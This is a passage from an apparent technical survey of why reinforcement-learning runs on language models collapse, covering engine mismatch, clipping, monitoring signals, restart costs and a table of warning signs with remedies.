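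A similar fault appeared in *GLM-5* (2026), from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. To save computation, the model attends only to the earlier tokens that a small component selects as most relevant. Fast versions of this selection step could return different tokens for the same input, and performance fell drastically after a few steps of reinforcement learning. A slightly slower version that always returns the same tokens for the same input solved the problem. The video company Kwai made the same choice for its model, according to the *Kwai Keye-VL-2.0 Technical Report* (2026).

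Remedies don't always transfer. Baidu combined GSPO with a published method that discards text with a large mismatch. The *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* states that entropy then collapsed rapidly because the method discarded many answers that the model had been confident about. Other causes of instability have nothing to do with engines. *GLM-4.5V and GLM-4.1V-Thinking* (2025) lists meaningless reasoning in the supervised fine-tuning data, which could make later training collapse, and a bonus for varied token choices, which led to garbled text.

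By 2025, large developers were describing unstable reinforcement learning as openly as academics had in 2023. The two groups also overlap more. Qi and colleagues work at Sea AI Lab and the National University of Singapore, and Song's co-authors come from several universities and Alibaba. Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba also share one academic complaint about PPO. They left its critic out of their study because they found it "inherently difficult (if not impossible)" to obtain reliable value models in a general way.

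But these reports don't prove that the complaints of 2023 were right about PPO-based RLHF. Most of the evidence comes from GRPO or simpler methods, with answers thousands of tokens long and rewards from automatic checks. Some of the systems leave out the KL penalty, and GRPO may be more fragile than PPO when models use tools, as Deng and colleagues noted. PPO uses the same ratio and clipping, so mismatched engines should distort its updates in the same way, though the effect is probably smaller with the shorter answers typical of RLHF. None of the controlled experiments described here measured the effect with a critic and a learned reward model.

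### Detecting and restarting bad runs

A team that notices a collapse early loses less. If a run costs C and fails with probability p, and the team stops each failed run after a fraction f of its planned length, the average cost of a usable model is

C × (1 + f p / (1 − p))

If 40% of runs fail, a team that discovers failures only at the end uses, on average, the compute of 1.67 full runs for each successful one, compared with 1.11 if it stops failed runs a sixth of the way through.

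Qi and colleagues found that the mismatch between engines grew before every collapse they saw, and Lu also recommends monitoring it as a warning signal. Comparing the training engine only with itself can miss the problem. In the VeXact experiments with recomputed probabilities, the KL divergence calculated from PPO's ratio stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling.

*GAC* (2026) proposes another signal, the alignment between consecutive updates. These updates point in largely unrelated directions in a healthy run, but they had begun to line up in the runs that collapsed. Song and colleagues saw the same pattern but found it less useful near the stability boundary, where the updates lined up only shortly before the collapse.

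*What Broke & Why* (2026), a catalogue of failures in reinforcement learning, matches warning signs with likely causes.

| Warning sign | Likely cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly identical answers after about 30 steps | Clipping stops unlikely tokens from gaining probability | Raise the upper clipping limit |
| Almost all tokens clipped within 50 steps, in a mixture-of-experts model | The choice of experts changed between passes | GSPO, or a lower learning rate |
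| Reward rises but test scores fall from the first step | Training and testing format the prompts differently | Use the same formatting code for both |
| Sudden collapse at the best score | The learning rate is still at its maximum | Lower it gradually |
| Undefined loss at the first step | GRPO's clipping limit of 0.2 used with GSPO | A limit of about 0.0003 |

Restarting from a checkpoint helps only if something changes, because a run on the unstable side of Song and colleagues' boundary would presumably collapse again with the same settings. At ByteDance, moving to different processors removed much of the mismatch. Some teams intervene before a run becomes unstable. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes periodically replacing the reference model during a long GRPO run, one of several measures against instability. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that never trains on tokens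 more than two steps old.

These reports don't include how often developers stop or restart a run, so outsiders can't calculate how much the developers' success depends on doing so. Good monitoring probably makes failures less disruptive. But a lack of mature infrastructure is a poor explanation for the complaints of 2023, because separate engines, asynchronous generation and mixture-of-experts models are features of large, fast systems. A small group that generates and trains with the same program, one batch at a time, avoids most of the faults these features cause.

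That advantage is disappearing as universities adopt the same open-source software as companies, because fixes spread through it quickly. For example, several widely used frameworks, including VeRL and OpenRLHF, soon added the correction proposed by Yao and colleagues. Hardware is harder to share, and if Lu's figures hold generally, a group with A100 processors could run the same code as a company with H20s and see a mismatch at least ten times as large.
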